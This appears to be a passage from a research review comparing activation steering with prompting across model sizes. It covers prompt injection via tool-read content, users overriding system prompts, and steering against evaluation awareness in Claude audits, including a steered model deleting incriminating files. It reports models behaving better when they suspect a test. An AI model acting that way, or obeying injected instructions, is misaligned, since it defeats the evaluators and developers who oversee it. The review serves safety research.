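Before training, the larger Llama model detected fewer injections than the smaller one. After training, the larger Qwen and Llama models were better at detecting them than the smaller models in their families, but Gemma 2 9B outperformed Llama 3 70B. QwQ, the one reasoning model, did about as well as the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. None of the trained models gave a false alarm on ordinary inputs.

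The larger of the two Qwen 2.5 models was slightly harder to steer towards a wrong answer than the smaller one before training, but easier to steer after it. Both models were steered with the same range of strengths, but the same strength may have pushed one harder than the other, so neither difference is strong evidence about how size affects resistance.

Part of the increase in wrong answers occurred because the trained models stayed fluent at high steering strengths. At those strengths, the original models often wrote nonsense, which didn't count as the wrong answer the vector was meant to produce, while the trained models gave that answer. Training may have taught them to write coherently while a vector was present, which widened the range of strengths at which steering worked.

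The training also did a lot of damage. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before training and 23% after. The results show that a model can reliably detect a vector and still be steered by it. They don't show that detection itself makes a model easier to steer, because a model that could detect steering but was less damaged might resist it better.

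McKenzie and colleagues found something similar when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to correct itself, using artificial examples of off-topic answers followed by an acknowledgement of the mistake and a new attempt. After training, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer didn't rise. Neither study trained a model to give the right answer while a vector pushed it towards a wrong one. Both teams suggest trying this, which would be a more direct way to produce resistance.

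Detecting steering could cause problems even if the model doesn't resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa point out that a model that detects steering during a safety test could change its behaviour in response, making the test less informative. Their detectors recognised vectors similar to those used in training, but in Gemma they caught only 1% of vectors made with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. Researchers might be able to avoid detection by changing how they make the vector, provided that the new one steers the model as well.

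## Where prompts fail, and what steering is still useful for

Steering can still be useful even though prompting beats most steering methods on average. Suppose a prompt works in 95 conversations out of 100 and a vector works in 80. The vector is still worth having if it works in some of the five where the prompt fails. So it's important to know which tasks prompts fail at, and whether they still fail as models improve.

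Prompts are likely to work poorly when someone else's text contradicts them. They may also work poorly when the aim is to change what a model believes about its situation. The main example of this second case is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers have tried steering in both cases.

### Keeping a concept out

Most of the AxBench results concern getting a concept into an answer. Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested how well their trained RePS vectors keep one out, which they call suppression. They had a language model rewrite the test questions to draw out the concept. To suppress it, they either applied the vector at a negative strength or used a system prompt, written by GPT-4o-mini, that told the model to avoid the concept. The score reverses the concept rating, so that a fluent, relevant answer without the concept earns the maximum of 2:

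suppression score = 3 / (1/(2 − concept) + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

| | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.447 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| RePS, middle layer | 1.205 | 1.100 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| RePS ÷ prompting | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Prompting leads at every size, but it doesn't improve with size as it did when the task was to add a concept, where its score more than doubled over the same four models. One reason may be that a 2-billion-parameter model can already avoid a topic fairly easily, which leaves larger models less room to improve. The drop between 9 and 12 billion parameters may be due to answer length, since the Gemma 3 models could write six times as much and so had more chances to mention the concept. Within each generation of Gemma, prompting's score changed by no more than 0.05.

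### When the user contradicts the system prompt

Wu, Yu and colleagues then repeated the test with a user who asks the model to disregard its system prompt. They used 20 features that a program can check for, such as a telephone number in the answer.

| | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.774 | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| RePS, middle layer | 0.808 | 0.952 | 0.870 | 0.734 |
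| RePS, late layer | 0.557 | 0.518 | Not tested | Not tested |

The system prompt's score falls with each increase in model size. Wu, Yu and colleagues explain that the attack is an instruction, so a model that follows instructions better is also more likely to obey it. The user can't cancel a steering vector with an instruction.

But the user's request still pushes a steered model towards the unwanted feature, and this effect may get stronger in models that follow instructions more closely. Between 9 and 27 billion parameters, the steering score fell by 23%, compared with 51% for the system prompt. The vector's advantage over the system prompt also depends on the layer, and in both Gemma 2 models a vector at the late layer did worse than the prompt.

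Repeating the system prompt after the user's message didn't help against this attack, scoring only 0.320 at 9 billion parameters and 0.135 at 27 billion. It worked much better against a different attack, which fills the prompt with examples of answers that break the rule. Against that attack, steering the 12-billion-parameter model worked far better than a system prompt placed before the question, but only about as well as one placed after it. However, placing the system prompt after the question makes the model more likely to reveal what the prompt contains.

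### Training a model to rank its instructions

The explanation that models better at following instructions are easier to attack assumes that they give the system prompt no special authority. Developers can train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's message. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chat format of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has no separate place for a system prompt, so the prompt's text goes in the user's turn. Gemma 3, which had the lowest system-prompt score, therefore received two competing instructions that both seemed to come from the user.

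Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. When only one instruction was present, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt gave one instruction and the user gave the other, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 96% in the most obedient model. To find out how much of this was due to the system prompt's authority, they also put both instructions in the user's message:

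authority = (share following the system prompt) − (share following the same instruction when it comes first in the user's message)

| Model | Authority of the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |

The system prompt has more authority in larger Gemma 4 models, whereas the attack results for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 got worse with size. Wording modelled on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, reduced the two Llama models' compliance to 2% or less. The largest Gemma 4 model kept following the system prompt under every wording tested.

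A larger benchmark suggests that the number of parameters matters less than training. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between system prompts and users. GPT 5.4 followed the system prompt in 98.3% of cases, Gemma 4 31B in 95.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1%. Qwen 3 235B did so in only 60.4%, although it has more than seven times as many parameters as Gemma.

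Better wording also helped. When McCauley and colleagues strengthened a rule, partly by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%, and Qwen's rose from 33.1% to 70.6%. By contrast, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes an earlier result in which simply stating the order of priority in the prompt helped little. A specific rule with a specific warning may work better than a general statement of rank, or newer models may respond better to both.

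Some prompt failures are harder to fix by rewording the prompt. In the same benchmark, McCauley and colleagues hid conflicting instructions in emails, web pages and other material that the model read through a tool. Models ignored these instructions 69.6% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 always ignored them, but Qwen did so only 5.4% of the time, and a detailed warning in its system prompt barely changed its score. A vector that suppresses a particular behaviour might help such a model, but the benchmark doesn't include steering.

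Developers are still improving this kind of training. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) notes that gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, learned during post-training to rank system messages above developers' messages, and those above users'. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to follow the system prompt when a user contradicts it. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, October 2026) reports that models with 9 and 12 billion parameters got significantly better at this after training on examples in which the system prompt and the user set different tasks. Nobody seems to have repeated the RePS attack on a model with such training, where steering's advantage would probably be smaller.

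Steering could also support the system prompt directly. For each of four conflicts between the system prompt and the user, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates answers that follow the system prompt from answers that follow the user. They averaged the four directions and added the result at layer 12. Among intelligible answers, the share that followed the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. One such vector could support many rules, whereas RePS needs a new vector for each. But the vector was tested only on the four conflicts it came from, and it had almost no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and order. Another direction, which distinguished the two kinds of answer better, raised compliance to only 15.6%.

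### Making a test seem real

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test won't show how it behaves in real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model remarked too often that it was being tested. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply in its review of Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. The problem may be growing. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a forum post about that model's system card, Opus 4.8 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, although one set of audit data suggested the opposite.

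Instructions work best for telling a model what to do, so adding a sentence that says the situation is real may not change what the model believes. The model can still compare the claim with the rest of the scenario, and it might treat an unprompted assurance that nothing is a test as evidence of a test.

Steering vectors for this purpose usually come from such sentences. Heidari and colleagues, for example, subtract activations for prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" from those for prompts such as "You are talking to a real user". The vector reproduces some of the sentence's effect without adding a claim to the text that the model might not accept. The model may still be able to detect the vector, however, since Fonseca Rivera and Africa showed that models can learn to report vectors in their activations.

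In September 2026, Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, compared steering with changes to the prompt in six models of up to about 14 billion parameters. They didn't tell the models that the situation was real. Instead, another language model rewrote each prompt to remove signs of a test, such as a multiple-choice layout. For steering, they subtracted a difference-in-means vector for evaluation awareness at four layers. The test used 200 prompts that the models had confidently labelled as evaluations, and the table shows how often each model changed its label to deployment (real use):

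| Model | Edited prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 46.5% | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% | 15.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% | 39.0% | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5% | 23.5% | 69.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0% | 41.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 25.5% | 63.0% |

Editing the prompt works better than steering in every model, but its lead nearly disappears in the largest Gemma and shrinks from 36 percentage points in the smaller Phi-3 model to 7 in the larger. This is the opposite of the AxBench trend. Singh and Chaudhary think that small models mostly judge by format, which an editor can remove, while larger ones also consider the purpose of the question or recognise a known benchmark. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons that models below 5 billion parameters gave for their labels, but about 60% of those given by Phi-3 Medium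 and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

Combining prompting and steering works better than either alone in every model, so a tester has little reason to use only one. On Gemma 3 12B, the combination changed the label for 70.5% of the prompts, compared with the roughly 64% expected if the two methods succeeded or failed independently.

This test measures only the label the model gives when asked. A model could label a prompt as deployment and still behave as it would in a test. Singh and Chaudhary also used the same steering strength in every model, which may have steered the larger ones more strongly.

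Heidari and colleagues avoided that problem by scaling the strength to each model's activations, and their results suggest the opposite. A judge rated how clearly answers expressed awareness of being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by up to about 0.7 in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, but only about 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The effect also grew with each stage of Olmo's training after the base model, which fits the evidence that instruction tuning makes steering more effective.

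But auditors usually want to steer in the opposite direction, towards "deployment". This experiment couldn't show much about that, because at least 93.9% of each model's unsteered answers already scored 0, which left almost nothing for steering to remove. The two studies therefore don't establish whether suppressing evaluation awareness gets easier or harder as models get larger.

### Steering Claude during audits

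Anthropic has tried suppressing evaluation awareness in its production models, which are much more capable than the open ones above. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes tests with ten SAE features, including one for fake or suspicious content, and four vectors from contrasting prompts. Researchers steered against one feature or vector at a time, at every token. They tuned the strength by trial and error and excluded garbled answers.

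The main test used 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to do something wrong, such as destroying evidence. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said in more than 80% of cases that it might be in a test, and it never took the bad action. Every vector made it voice this suspicion less often. With some vectors, it also misbehaved, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Ten random features reduced the voiced suspicion less and produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour wasn't simply a result of disturbing the model.

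Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but it left misbehaviour at zero in a test about financial crimes. Even with the most effective vectors, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 did without steering. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for some, but not all, of the model's good behaviour in tests.

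Steering also had side effects that make the result harder to interpret. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it in writing, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that the vector may have pushed the model to carry out every available action or damaged its reasoning. Either could cause misbehaviour in a model that still suspected a test. Long conversations also required a lower steering strength to keep the model coherent. A vector might also mix evaluation awareness with something related to ethics, although Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour.

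Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, by applying four vectors made from contrasting prompts at every layer. The strength was a tenth of the typical length of the activations, which was about the highest that didn't cause odd or garbled text. As a control, the researchers made vectors from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

The vector with the largest effect came from a single pair of sentences, one describing a simulated test and the other an ordinary conversation. With this vector, Opus 4.6 voiced less suspicion and cooperated more often with misuse and harmful system prompts. Its overall rate of misbehaviour rose above the unsteered rate for Opus 4.5 but stayed below that for Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour remained near zero in three tests of sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime. Accuracy on biology questions didn't change significantly,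 so there was no sign that the model had been hiding its abilities or that steering had damaged them.

Anthropic also checked whether the model still recognised a test without saying so. For the blackmail scenarios, the researchers used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Steering nearly eliminated voiced awareness, but the oracle's descriptions still showed signs of unvoiced awareness fairly often. The threshold was low, since one suggestive description among 50 sampled tokens was enough to count. The vector was already near the highest usable strength, so the researchers couldn't remove the rest by steering harder.

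The increase in misuse might show how Opus 4.6 would behave in real use, or it might occur because steering against evaluation awareness removes one of the model's normal safeguards. Anthropic notes that thinking about tests may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it would presumably do that in real conversations too. In that case, the steered results would make the model look worse than it is.

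Auditors can also use steering to look for the causes of a behaviour. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an investigation of reckless actions the model took while working on its own. Steering with vectors for positive emotions such as peacefulness made the model deliberate less and act more destructively. Vectors for frustration or a cautious, analytical character had the opposite effect. The unsteered model's activations showed the same pattern before destructive actions. This would be hard to test with a prompt, because an instruction to be peaceful might also tell the model how to act.

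### What each view predicts

The three views of how size affects steering lead to different forecasts:

| | Everyday control | Backup to prompts | Research and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting pulls ahead | Rarely worth the effort | Useful until training makes prompts reliable | Useful where no prompt can do the job |
| Larger models are harder to steer | Stops working | Gets weaker as models grow | Becomes unreliable |
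| Better methods keep pace | Competitive, at least for broad requests | Useful if the new methods withstand hostile text | Useful, with new methods for new models |

If prompting becomes more effective than steering, steering should become a specialist tool. A steering method that matched well-written prompts on detailed requests in a much larger model would count against this forecast. Steering should also lose its value as a backup once models reliably prioritize the system prompt over the user's instructions. Repeating the RePS attack on Gemma 4 31B would test this. If the system prompt withstood the attack, steering would add little, but if only a steering vector withstood it, steering would still have a use that better prompting hadn't removed.

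The most worrying forecast for audits comes from the view that larger models are harder to steer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* warns against relying on steering to counter evaluation awareness, after a test in which larger Gemma models became incoherent before they would state a false fact. The post says that more sophisticated methods might work for longer and seem to work on the best Claude models. But the most effective vector in Opus 4.6 was of the simplest kind, and it still changed the model's behaviour. That is evidence against an early failure, though the remaining unvoiced awareness is what we would expect if steering were starting to become less effective. The forecast would look wrong if the same audit, run at each new model's highest usable steering strength, continued to reduce unvoiced awareness by as much as it did in Opus 4.6, and right if the vectors' effects shrank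 towards those of random ones.

If the view that better methods keep pace is right, researchers should be able to find a vector that works in each new model without much more effort each time. The RePS attack scores are a mild warning, since they fell from 0.870 to 0.734 between the two Gemma 3 models under the same test. If they kept falling, that would count against this view, provided researchers had tuned each model's vector equally well. The view would also be weaker if the methods that come closest to prompting, which adjust to the user's text, were as easy to attack as prompts.

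Steering can be useful in an audit without outperforming prompting, but the auditor has to know whether it worked. If a vector stops a model from mentioning the test but the model still recognises the test, that recognition may be why it behaves well. An auditor who read only the model's output would then conclude that it behaves well even when it doesn't recognise a test.
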